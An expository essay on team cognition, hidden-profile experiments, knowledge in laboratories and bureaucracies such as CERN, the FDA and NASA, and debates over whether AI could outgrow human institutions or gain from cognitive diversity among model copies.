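DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, combined 65 studies of both ideas, which they called team cognition. After a correction for imprecise measurement, team cognition had an average correlation of 0.38 with team performance, which corresponds to about 14 per cent of the differences in performance between teams. A team's cohesion and working behaviour together explained 11.6 per cent of these differences, and adding team cognition raised this to 18.4 per cent.

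Measures of transactive memory had a correlation of 0.44 with performance, against 0.32 for measures of the knowledge members shared. The difference may come from how transactive memory is measured. Many of the questionnaires include questions about whether members coordinate well and trust each other's expertise, and members of a successful team are likely to say yes. For measures of specialisation alone, the correlation fell to 0.35, close to the figure for shared knowledge, so these results are weak evidence that dividing knowledge matters more than sharing it.

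The accuracy of team members' models did not clearly predict performance better than their similarity did, either. The correlation with performance was 0.34 for accuracy and 0.30 for similarity, a difference well within the margin of error. One reason may be that accuracy and similarity often go together, because people who have learned the same task correctly will also agree about it. The distinction should matter most when a whole team has learned the same mistake, but an average over many ordinary teams would hardly show this.

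Correlations also varied with the type of performance measure, averaging 0.44 when somebody rated the team's performance and 0.31 when researchers used objective results such as a simulation score. A supervisor who sees a team working smoothly may rate it highly partly for that reason.

### What one member knows and nobody mentions

A directory is most useful when the right answer depends on combining what different people know. Psychologists call such a problem a *hidden profile* if each member's own information points to the wrong choice. Suppose three people are choosing among candidates A, B and C, and every strength counts equally. Everyone knows B's four strengths and C's three. A has six strengths, but each person knows a different two of them.

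| Known strengths | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Second member | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Third member | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| All three together | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Everyone arrives thinking that A is the weakest candidate, and a vote would go to B. Discussion could correct this, but it probably won't. Suppose each person has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning any given strength they know. All three people know each of B's strengths, so the chance that somebody mentions it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. Only one person knows each of A's strengths, so the chance stays at 40 per cent. By the end, each member will know on average 3.6 of A's strengths (their own two and 1.6 of the other four) and all four of B's. B wins even if everybody listens carefully and nobody argues for a favourite.

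Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, ran a fuller version with students who met in groups of four to choose a student president. Candidate A had eight good points and each rival had four. In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of A's bad ones, although the group together had all the information. Candidate A was chosen by 83 per cent of the 18 fully informed groups, but by only 18 per cent of the 38 groups with divided information.

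Discussion often made matters worse. In one version of the experiment, members' support for B rose from 61 per cent before discussion to 75 per cent afterwards. People then remembered more good points about the winner, most of which they had all read beforehand. Groups that began split between B and C did no better, although the researchers had expected the disagreement to make them look harder and discover A. Every group with divided information that chose A had at least two members who favoured A at the start.

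The experimenters had warned everyone that others might have information they lacked. But nobody knew who had what, and the students handed back their descriptions before the discussion, so they had to argue from memory. The result might have been different if each person had first listed on a sheet of paper what they had read. The task also had no correct answer, though one candidate had more qualities that students in general liked.

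Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. As in earlier experiments, the groups talked more about what everyone knew, but only the amount of *unshared* information they discussed affected how well they decided. This is a problem for the advice to share talking time equally, since a group can take equal turns and spend them all on what everyone has read. Janssens and colleagues (2022), in *Collective intelligence in teams*, make a related objection to totals of speaking time, which hide how a conversation changes as the task changes.

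Knowing one another seems to help group members combine information that is split among them. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a case to solve. When each person had clues that the others lacked, groups in which at least two members knew each other were the most likely to identify the culprit. When everyone had all the clues, groups of strangers did best. The strangers tended to add up their separate opinions, which works well if everyone has seen the evidence but fails in a hidden profile. People who knew each other pooled their information instead.

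### An AI system on the team

None of these experiments included an AI system, but they suggest what to look for when one joins a human team. The system would hold part of the team's memory in Wegner's sense if people gave it information to store, stopped trying to remember that information, and asked for it later. A shared folder can do much of this, but with an AI system people would also have to judge how far to trust its answers on each subject.

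The clues people use to judge one another's knowledge may mislead them about a language model. If they assume that whoever has seen the most information knows the most, a model trained on an enormous collection of text will look like an expert on everything. But it won't have information about what the team decided on Tuesday unless somebody put that where the model could read it. People also tend to defer on subjects they know little about, where they are least likely to notice a wrong answer.

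In the example of the three candidates, an AI system given only the information all three members shared would have four strengths for B, three for C and none for A, so it would add support for B. If each member gave it their own notes before the meeting, it could count six strengths for A. The same system could therefore make the hidden profile harder or easier to solve, depending on what information people gave it.

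Replacing the model with a new version is also like replacing a team member, and it may happen without an announcement. The new version could be better at nearly everything and still fail on a kind of question the team had learned to leave to the old one. Researchers could test the effect of such a change by adapting the radio experiment. Some groups would practise with the AI system they later worked with, and others with a different one. Before each answer, the members would predict whether the system would get it right. Comparing the predictions with the answers would show whether people had learned what the system was good for or had only come to trust it.

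## How laboratories and bureaucracies store and produce knowledge

A ship's position is out of date within minutes, and the people who worked it out are usually still on the bridge to answer questions. A laboratory or government office, by contrast, may work on one question for years. During that time people leave, equipment gets replaced, and nobody can quite remember why the group ruled something out. What the group has learned then survives only in its records, its tools or the people who remain.

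### From a detector to an accepted result

In the 1980s, physicists at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, were looking for the top quark, a particle that theory predicted but nobody had observed. *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation*, by the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, describes how they worked on an experiment called UA2. CERN approved it in 1978, and the physicists took it apart in 1991. Between 1987 and 1990 they collected data in only four periods of about four months each. They spent far more time designing, building and testing the detector, and learning how it behaved.

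Particles from each collision left small signals in different parts of the detector. Computer programs combined these signals into tracks and energies, which the physicists used to work out which particles had probably passed through. Most of the recorded collisions were of no interest, but some of these looked just like the top-quark events the physicists wanted. They expected about 40 such events among six million that had passed a first test for containing an electron.

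Seeing no top quarks would tell them something only if they knew how many they should have seen. Suppose theory and a computer simulation predict that top quarks of a certain mass would have produced 10 events. The detector and the programs miss some events at every stage, and Knorr Cetina counted up to nine corrections of this kind for a single particle. If each of nine stages keeps 95 per cent of the events, the physicists will see 0.95⁹, or 63 per cent, of them, which is 6.3 on average. By the usual formula for rare events, the chance of seeing none is then e to the power −6.3, or about 0.2 per cent. They can therefore say that a top quark of that mass very probably does not exist. (A real analysis also has to allow for other events that look the same.)

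Different people will have worked on the nine figures over several years, and if one figure is badly wrong, the conclusion may be wrong too. Physicists told Knorr Cetina that purely experimental data "mean nothing by themselves". UA2 never found the top quark, which was too heavy for it to detect. Physicists at Fermilab, near Chicago, found it in 1995.

Knorr-Cetina, in *How Superorganisms Change*, found that high-energy physics collaborations avoided making hard decisions outright. Members reported to each other in great detail until one option seemed obvious. In 1989, for example, a physicist worried that the old computer writing UA2-style data to tape would not last through the next run. He wanted the manufacturer's figures on what share of the time such machines worked at each age. The team could use these to estimate how much data it might lose and compare that with the cost of a new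 computer, though the figures would not settle the matter.

Speakers at conferences represented the whole experiment and had not necessarily done the work they presented. The collaboration chose them partly because they had not yet had a turn or needed to be seen before applying for a job. Physicists elsewhere could hardly ignore the results, because the field had already done much of its selecting when it decided which detectors to build and which groups would take part. Selecting early saves argument later, but a flaw in the detector could affect every result it produces. A second experiment is a useful check. In 1990, CERN's director, Carlo Rubbia, showed measurements from UA2 and a Fermilab experiment on the same plot at a workshop on the laboratory's next collider.

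### Tools that change during the work

Researchers keep rebuilding their tools as they learn, whereas a ship's alidade and chart stay much the same from one voyage to the next. In *Research Laboratories as Evolving Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Nersessian, Kurz-Milcke and colleagues (2003) thought that earlier accounts of distributed cognition had not allowed for this rebuilding. They studied engineers who hoped to grow replacement blood vessels. The engineers could not test early versions in patients, so they built devices that imitate parts of the body. One of these, the flow loop, pushes fluid past living cells to reproduce the drag of blood on a vessel wall.

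An earlier researcher had altered the flow loop to deal with bacterial contamination, and the laboratory had used it on muscle cells. A new doctoral student wanted to test thicker material that did not lie flat, so she and another student changed the width of the slit the fluid runs through. To do this, she had to find out why the device had its present shape, because its design preserved her predecessors' decisions without recording their reasons.

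A newcomer could describe the machine that tests the strength of the engineered blood vessels only as the one with a hook and a "do not touch" sign. A senior student took old versions of another device, the bioreactor, off the shelf and explained what had been wrong with each. One researcher called building such devices "putting a thought into the bench top and seeing whether it works or not." The bioreactor stretches the vessels as a pulse would, but no blood-like fluid flows through them. An undergraduate who had worked in the lab for several semesters knew this and had an idea for fixing it.

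### What a laboratory meeting adds

*How scientists think* reports on a year the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university, where he recorded the weekly meetings. At one meeting, a researcher studying HIV presented five sets of findings and drew 11 conclusions. Colleagues narrowed, extended, replaced or rejected seven of the conclusions. In that laboratory, 30 per cent of the inferences combined premises from more than one person.

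In another laboratory, a researcher was studying two kinds of immune cell, one that causes disease in the heart and one that causes disease in the joints. Everybody had assumed that each kind goes only to its own organ, but he found both kinds in both places. The director asked what the two had in common, and the researcher thought of a colleague's earlier experiments. Several people then worked out that one mechanism probably lets the cells into an organ and a separate one starts the disease.

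Dunbar asked the researcher how the discovery had come about a week, a month, three months and nine months later. The researcher never recalled the analogies people had used at the meeting, or that others had shared in the reasoning. Someone who relied on this laboratory's papers, or on interviews with its members, would therefore miss much of how it makes discoveries.

Over four meetings in one laboratory that Dunbar studied, scientists rightly focused on unexpected findings. The 18 unexpected findings prompted 176 exchanges, while the 22 expected ones prompted 23. Dunbar thought laboratory groups did better than the strangers in brainstorming experiments because their members had overlapping training, common goals and slightly different knowledge. But he did not compare the meetings with people reasoning alone, and colleagues may change a conclusion for the worse.

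### Who knows the result

Knorr-Cetina wrote that the constant reporting in a physics experiment gives it "a sort of 'consciousness'", and that the individual no longer counts as the producer of the knowledge. Giere (2002), in *Distributed Cognition in Epistemic Cultures*, accepted her account of the work but not this conclusion. A sailor with an alidade can measure a bearing to within one degree, while a sailor judging by eye would do well to get within five, so the accuracy belongs to the sailor and the instrument together. People and machines likewise produce a physics result together, but Giere held that in both cases only the individual people know the result.

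Vaesen, in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, objected that Giere's account is still a theory of individual cognition. *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science* argues that positing a collective knower is a large commitment with little clear benefit, but that an account with no knower separates knowledge from the people who have it. Giere himself did not think there was an objective fact to settle the question.

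His position is simpler, but in his sense of "know", each physicist may know little more than the final number. None can check every step behind it, so each relies on colleagues for the rest. If the people who understood the detector's faults leave, the others will still know the number but will find it harder to defend.

### Files, offices and people of limited knowledge

Bureaucracies make work even less dependent on particular people. The German sociologist Max Weber described how in *Economy and Society* (1922). Each office has fixed duties and powers, and officials answer to a superior, make decisions under general rules and keep written files. The post and the files belong to the organisation, so a successor can take over both. Weber thought this made bureaucracy more precise and predictable than older forms of administration, but he also feared that it would be hard to escape.

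Herbert Simon explained in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) why such an arrangement helps. Somebody deciding alone cannot think of all the options or foresee all their consequences. An organisation supplies most of the premises for a decision, such as a task, a rule and facts that other people have established, so the official only has to work out what follows from them.

For example, a clerk at an insurance office in Shalizi's imagined town can price a fire policy without knowing anything about fires. An inspector has put the house in a class, and an actuary has found that one in 500 houses in that class burns down each year. If the house would cost $200,000 to replace, the clerk follows the form and divides by 500, which gives $400 a year before expenses. The inspector, the actuary and the clerk never have to meet. But if the classes leave out something important, such as old wiring, the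 clerk will get the price wrong and have no way to notice.

Shalizi thought that the schooling and large staffs behind such offices pay for themselves by making an industrial economy possible, which can then afford more of both. He added that people had become good at collective thinking without a theory of how it works or when it fails.

### A drug application at the FDA

In September 1960 an American company, William S. Merrell, asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. A chemist, a pharmacologist and a physician each reviewed a different part of the application. The physician, Frances Kelsey, had joined the agency the month before. By law, the company could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. But if the reviewers found the application incomplete, the company had to send more evidence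 and the 60 days began again.

The reviewers thought the evidence of safety was poor and sent the application back. In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed numb hands and feet after taking thalidomide for a long time. She asked the company about this and later asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company complained to her superiors, who supported her. In November doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and in March 1962 the company withdrew its application.

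When Kelsey first objected to thalidomide, nobody at the FDA knew that it harmed unborn children. She could still block it because she only had to show that the application was incomplete. But a less careful reviewer could have let the 60-day limit pass, and the drug would have been approved automatically. The procedure also covered only sales, so Merrell could legally give tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on patients. Some of those patients had babies with birth defects. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962.

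### What written instructions leave out

*Tacit knowledge* is what people use in practice but have not written down, and perhaps cannot. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied it by asking who had managed to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins found nobody who had succeeded from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one, and many still failed at first.

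Scientists sometimes withheld information from rivals. One told Collins that he always told the truth but not the whole truth. Often, however, the people with a working laser did not know what made it work. For example, Collins says in Physics Today's *Q&A* that someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, making the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. A visitor to another laboratory would have seen a metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode.

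The experts could also ask for more precision than was needed. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to match them very exactly. One British group found such electrodes impossible to make. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American group used aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

Some tacit knowledge, such as how long a wire in a laser should be, can be written down once somebody knows that it matters. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers for a TEA laser, but one laboratory that used it still began by telephoning its authors. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal goes on vibrating, which Western physicists could not match for about 20 years, partly because they lacked the Russians'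 skills. An AI system that had read every article on such an experiment would still lack whatever the authors left out, unless it could work that out or experiment for itself.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented, and making them again would partly require reinvention. In *The Independent*, they recalled that physicists had at first expected design to be the easy part of the wartime bomb project. The laboratory at Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff.

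There is some evidence against the idea that design knowledge would disappear. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a secret American experiment of the 1960s in which three young physicists with no weapons experience tried to design a bomb from unclassified sources. Weapons experts judged the result credible. But the physicists knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and because they did not have to build anything, the experiment provides little evidence about manufacturing skills.

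### The *Challenger* launch

An organisation's records can preserve a mistake as well as a skill. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Two rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and found that managers had mostly followed the rules, although many people had concluded that they knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule.

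After a flight in 1981, engineers found for the first time that hot gas had eroded a ring. The design did not allow for this, so they investigated, concluded that there was still a margin of safety and recorded the risk as acceptable. When it happened again, they compared the new damage with the old and with their tests, and accepted it again. Each review relied on the ones before, until the engineers expected damage that had once surprised them. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She thought that schedule pressure affected decisions mainly by shaping what people regarded as normal.

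Freezing weather was forecast for the launch, and the evening before, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous flight. NASA managers objected that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. The company's managers then discussed it among themselves and withdrew the advice.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, the engineers concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings. When the commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage, the pattern became much clearer. All four launches at 63°F or below had shown damage, compared with three of about 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 24 launches would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300. That figure exaggerates how obvious the danger was, because the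 commission chose the dividing line after the accident. But the data for every flight were in the organisation's records, and nobody brought them together that evening.

Some of the engineers later testified that they felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. At the FDA, gaps in the evidence had kept thalidomide off the market, but here they counted in favour of launching.

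## The argument that AI cannot outgrow human institutions by itself

Some critics of the intelligence explosion think that however much an AI system improves its own thinking, part of what it needs lies outside it, in institutions. Similarly, on the evening before the *Challenger* launch, a cleverer engineer might have thought to plot damage against temperature for every shuttle flight, but that engineer would have relied on records other people had kept and could not have stopped the launch alone.

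Their target is an idea of the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing. In a 1965 passage that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes, Good wrote that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and would so leave human intelligence far behind. The objection has three steps, though most of its defenders argue for only some of them:

1. Much of the human power to solve problems lies in institutions, meaning their roles, records, rules and tools, and not in individual minds.
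2. An individual mind does not gain this power just by becoming more capable.
3. An AI that improves only itself will therefore meet a limit that institutions set.

Studies of crews, laboratories and government offices provide good support for step 1. Step 2 is also hard to deny. A brilliant doctor does not acquire a hospital's patient records or nurses just by walking in. But the doctor could apply for a job there or open a clinic. Step 3 therefore requires two further premises: that the AI needs what institutions have in order to keep improving, and that it can neither obtain this nor build a substitute.

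There are three different arguments for this claim, and the insurance office in Shalizi's imagined town illustrates each. The argument from *origin* is that an AI can learn only what human institutions have already found out. The clerk's figure of one fire a year per 500 houses, for example, exists because insurers recorded fires for years. The argument from *constitution* is that the institution is part of the competence and nobody can copy it into a single mind. Pricing policies well means inspecting houses, hearing complaints and revising the classes, so a copy of this year's price table would soon be out of date. The argument from *access* is that an AI might price policies better than the company does and still have no right to see its claims files or sell a policy.

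The argument also covers only an AI that "improves only itself". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can involve AI agents, people, automated tests and computing equipment, without one AI rewriting its own code. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, an earlier analysis of Good's idea, uses the word "agency" instead of "agent" to include well-coordinated groups. The argument could therefore be right about a solitary AI without refuting the usual forecast.

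### Can an AI build its institutions in?

The philosopher David Chalmers, who had proposed the extended mind thesis with Andy Clark, published a careful version of the forecast in 2010. He argued that human-level AI would lead within decades to AI above human level, and then to AI as far above us as we are above mice. He acknowledged that a catastrophe, a shortage of resources or a lack of interest could prevent this.

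The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen objected in *A brain in a vat cannot break out* (*Journal of Consciousness Studies*, 2012) that intelligence depends on rich sensory and physical interaction with the world, so it could not arise in a closed system. He expected superhuman intelligence, but only in a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the Global Brain. His view is a strong form of the constitution reading.

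In *The singularity*, Chalmers (2012) answered that if bodies and culture are crucial to intelligence, "AI can simply build them in". Engineers could put the AI in a robot and surround it with other intelligent systems. They could also simulate its physical and cultural surroundings along with its brain, though this would take more computing power.

The simulated laboratory is the weaker of the two suggestions, because it can give a new and correct result only if the simulation already follows the real laws that govern the experiment. We know those laws for much of physics, but mostly not for the effect of a new drug on a pregnancy. Using a real robot among other real AI systems avoids this problem, but anyone who suggests it concedes a good deal to Heylighen, because what improves is then a society of machines in contact with the world. Whether that society must include people is still in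 dispute. The need for sensory contact with the world is a reason to use robots and experiments, but it doesn't obviously require human colleagues.

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, comes closest to stating the whole argument. Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, lists 23 constraints on general intelligence and holds that progress on one does not carry over to the others. Under the constraint called "institutional intelligence", Bakshi argues that much human problem-solving capacity is in the rules, norms and organisations that coordinate people, and that a system outside them lacks something it needs to solve problems on the scale of a civilisation. Bakshi cites Hutchins's navigation team in support, but relies mainly on the example of law, where judges learn to reason from earlier decisions and their own decisions then bind later judges.

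Bakshi also borrows eight requirements for law from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, among them that rules be public, clear and consistent, and that officials apply them as declared. To participate in such a legal order rather than just serve as a tool within it, an agent must be able to reason about all eight and act accordingly. A single system could acquire this ability through better training, in which case institutions would not limit the ability. The system would also need a position, that of judge, which is a matter of access because other people have to grant it.

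Bakshi's conclusion is more cautious than the argument requires. Bakshi concedes that this constraint does not identify a particular feature that current systems lack, and leaves open whether a general AI built as one system would be "insufficient or merely incomplete". A merely incomplete system might still improve itself a great deal. Bakshi also says explicitly that the paper is not an argument that artificial general intelligence is impossible.

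### An explosion with many minds in it

James Evans, one of Farrell's co-authors on the *Science* article, has since taken the social view of AI further with two colleagues at Google. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the idea of one giant mind raising itself to godlike intelligence, calling it "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption".

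Their main evidence is historical. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social units rather than from better individual brains. Language let people build on knowledge that no one person could reconstruct, and writing, law and bureaucracy then moved some of that knowledge into lasting institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand how the accounts served the economy, so the system was in practice more intelligent than the scribe. They also cite signs of debate inside single reasoning models, and conclude that more powerful AI will come from richer societies of people and agents.

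Their example of primate intelligence growing with the size of social groups fits badly. Bakshi cites the anthropologist Robin Dunbar for the view that social life drove the expansion of the human neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which would mean that individual brains improved too. In the other examples, people's brains stayed much the same, so the gains had to come from organisation. An AI developer, by contrast, can improve both the model and the way its copies work together.

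Evans and colleagues accept the idea of an intelligence explosion but dispute its form. They write that "the intelligence explosion is already here" and expect billions of people to work with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. Agents would copy themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, defines superintelligence as a system more capable than large human organisations. It lists big collectives of AI agents as one of four routes to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new methods and recursive improvement.

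Evans and colleagues say that humans remain in the loop, partly as a forecast and partly as a recommendation, since they argue that no single concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. That is a good reason to keep people in charge of some roles, but it does not show that the work would fail without them. They also write that a courtroom functions because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them, which suggests that the work could continue without people. If so, the question for each role is whether an AI can fill it well enough and whether people will let it.

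### Organisations already improve themselves

People observed that organisations improve themselves long before there were AI agents. A company that earns more can hire better analysts and buy faster computers, which help it earn even more. It can also pay for AI research. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that most human intelligence lies in civilisation's shared tools and knowledge, which have been improving themselves for a long time without an intelligence explosion.

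The usual reply is that this loop runs at human speed. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* grants that a corporation can do far more than one person if the job splits into human-sized pieces, such as the parts of a smartphone, but adds that no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) adds that positive feedback loops differ enormously in speed, as a growing company and the neutrons in a nuclear weapon show. People also have to pass on what they know by talking, and every newborn starts from nothing, whereas a developer can copy a trained model in minutes.

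Chalmers made a similar point about timing. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that rising IQ scores and cultural development would produce vastly greater intelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that a gain of three IQ points a decade would add up to only 90 points in 300 years, and he saw little reason to expect culture to make up the difference in that time.

MIRI argues that human minds combine badly, citing a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated online with the help of four chess masters. This is only one game, and the crowd chose its moves by voting, which does not give people different jobs as a ship's crew does to its advantage. The reply about speed is convincing for work that consists of thinking, writing and talking. It is less convincing for work that has to wait for events, such as an insurer finding out how many houses burn down this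 year.

### What would count as evidence

The origin reading is the easiest to test, and it already looks weak as a claim about limits. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned from records of human games. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without them by playing against itself, and after three days it was far better than any human. MIRI remarks that humanity must have taught itself in much the same way, since it had no outside teacher.

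In Go, the rules determine who has won, so a program can score millions of its own games. Mathematics is a harder case, but a computer can check a formal proof. Genewein and colleagues list two proofs produced by AI systems. One shows that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. The other is a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing. The systems' knowledge of mathematics came from people, but they proved things people had not. The origin reading would gain support if AI kept stalling in fields where results can't be checked automatically, even when it could run its own experiments. A developer could also remove one field from a model's training text, give the model instruments, and see how much of the field it rediscovered.

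A test of the constitution reading would compare a single AI system, a team of AI agents with its own roles and records, and a team that includes people. All three would need the same computing power, information and permissions. If the single system did as well as the teams over months of work, the reading would be wrong. If the AI team matched the mixed team but the single system did not, organisation would matter but human members would not. Heylighen's view holds only if the mixed team does best and continues to do so as the models improve.

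Bakshi's proposed tests would not settle whether AI can outgrow human institutions by itself. Bakshi predicts that models' scores on coordinating with other agents will correlate more closely with their scores on learning across fields than either will with their scores on causal reasoning. That result would show which abilities go together, but a group of AI agents could score well with no human institution involved.

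To test whether access is the main limit, one would keep the model the same and change what it may do. If a model achieves far more once somebody gives it a laboratory and a budget, then access was holding it back. If each new model achieves far more under unchanged permissions, access is not yet the main limit. Rough figures suggest how much access to hardware could matter. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on it 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Together these multiply to about 11-fold a year, or 180,000-fold over five years. An AI confined to its present hardware could improve only the algorithms, which at the same rate would give 3⁵, or 243-fold, over five years. The rest of the growth depends on investors and chip factories. But an AI that fitted ten years of algorithmic progress into one would gain 3¹⁰,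 or about 59,000-fold, in that year.

Whether AI could outgrow human institutions by itself depends on how much of its research consists of waiting for things outside its control. MIRI imagined AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster and have computers, but cannot do new experiments in physics or biology, and guessed that progress might speed up only 50-fold. That guess implies that just 2 per cent of the original research time was spent waiting for things that did not get faster. If the share were 10 per cent, the speed-up would be less than 10-fold, and if it were half, less than 2-fold.

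## Why groups gain from members who differ, and whether copies of one AI model can supply it

An AI developer that wants a hundred researchers can train one model and run a hundred copies of it. A university that hires a hundred people also gets a hundred different educations and sets of hunches. Researchers call such differences in information, methods or ways of representing a problem *cognitive diversity*. Cognitive diversity helps groups in several ways, and copies of a single model can reproduce some of these benefits much more easily than others.

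### Dividing a problem among identical workers

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They could study X-ray photographs, or they could guess and build models. Everybody agreed that studying photographs was more likely to work, so every chemist sensibly chose it. But only building models could have revealed this molecule's structure, so they never found it.

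Suppose 20 chemists are trying to find a chemical structure, and they have two methods. Method A has a 0.6 chance of success and method B has a 0.3 chance. Each needs ten people and gains nothing from more. If everyone works on A, the chance of finding the structure is 0.6. If ten work on each and the outcomes are independent, the chance that both methods fail is 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.28, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.72.

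Kitcher assumed for simplicity that the two methods could not both succeed, so their chances of success add up to 0.9. A second method helps the group most when it succeeds where the first one fails, and splitting up would gain nothing if B could work only when A did.

He also considered methods for which each extra worker raises the chance of success by less than the one before. The best number of people to put on A is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k, where N is the size of the group, p₁ and p₂ are the chances the two methods would have with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly the methods approach those chances as people are added. If k is 0.2 and the chances are again 0.6 and 0.3, a group of 20 should put about 12 people on A and 8 on B, while a group of four should put everyone on A.

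None of this requires the chemists to differ from one another. Twenty copies of one AI model could divide the work the same way if somebody told them to.

People may need a reason to work on the less promising method, and Kitcher thought ambition could provide one. Suppose there are now 30 chemists and a prize for finding the structure. Everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all 30 use method A, each has a 2 per cent chance of the prize. If ten of them moved to method B, everybody's chance would rise to 3 per cent, and nobody would then gain by switching. But a chemist who moved alone would have no chance, because B needs ten people. Kitcher's remedy was the laboratory director, who can switch methods and bring the students along.

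Science usually gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argued that this rule spreads effort efficiently among research programmes when a second success would add little. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that this depends on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate. If the first result may be wrong, a second team does valuable work by checking it, but the rule gives that team little reward. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon found that the results of Kitcher's and Strevens's models change when two key assumptions are slightly weakened, according to Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good division of work depends on institutions as well as individual incentives.

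A developer can assign ten copies of a model to each method without offering any of them a prize, but someone still has to decide which methods are worth assigning copies to. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that no force was strong enough to move continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and Kitcher thought science was better off for it. If all geologists had thought alike, they might all have accepted the calculations, and a manager who agreed with them would have had no reason to assign anyone to work on drift.

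### When the best solvers all get stuck in the same place

The best-known argument that a group needs different minds comes from the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page. Their 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, modelled people who improve a solution step by step, each with their own method of finding a better one. *The Logic of Diversity* suggests imagining them taking turns, each starting where the last one got stuck.

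Suppose several engineers are improving a design that can score up to 100. The two best engineers work in much the same way, and each gets stuck at 80. A weaker engineer gets stuck at 60 alone, but knows a change that raises the 80-point design to 85. One of the best engineers can then raise it to 95. Without the weaker engineer, the two best would have stayed at 80, even working together. The University Record's *Diverse groups find better solutions to problems, U-M researcher says* reports that in Hong and Page's models, random groups of 10, 20 and even 40 did better on average than groups of the same size made up of the best individuals.

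They also proved a theorem, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". It assumes that somebody in the pool can improve any solution short of the best one, and it allows many people in the pool to use exactly the same method. If the pool is large enough, the top performers will all be duplicates of the best solver and get stuck in the same places. A large enough random group will include everyone it needs to reach the best solution.

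In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson calls Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed" and holds that their theorem shows almost nothing about diversity. The theorem's assumptions nearly contain its conclusion, because a group that can always improve on any imperfect solution will beat one person repeated many times. In practice, experts differ from one another, and a random group may lack the person it needs. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a later replication, concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models do not reliably show when.

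The assumption about duplicates is much more realistic for AI than for people. A developer that runs a hundred copies of its best model has the kind of team that loses in the theorem. Whether a better team is available depends on the other assumption, that some other model can make progress wherever the best one gets stuck.

### Evidence that spreads too quickly

A group can also become too uniform because everyone gets the same information. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this in the late 2000s by simulating scientists who test whichever of two treatments currently looks better and share their results with the colleagues they are connected to.

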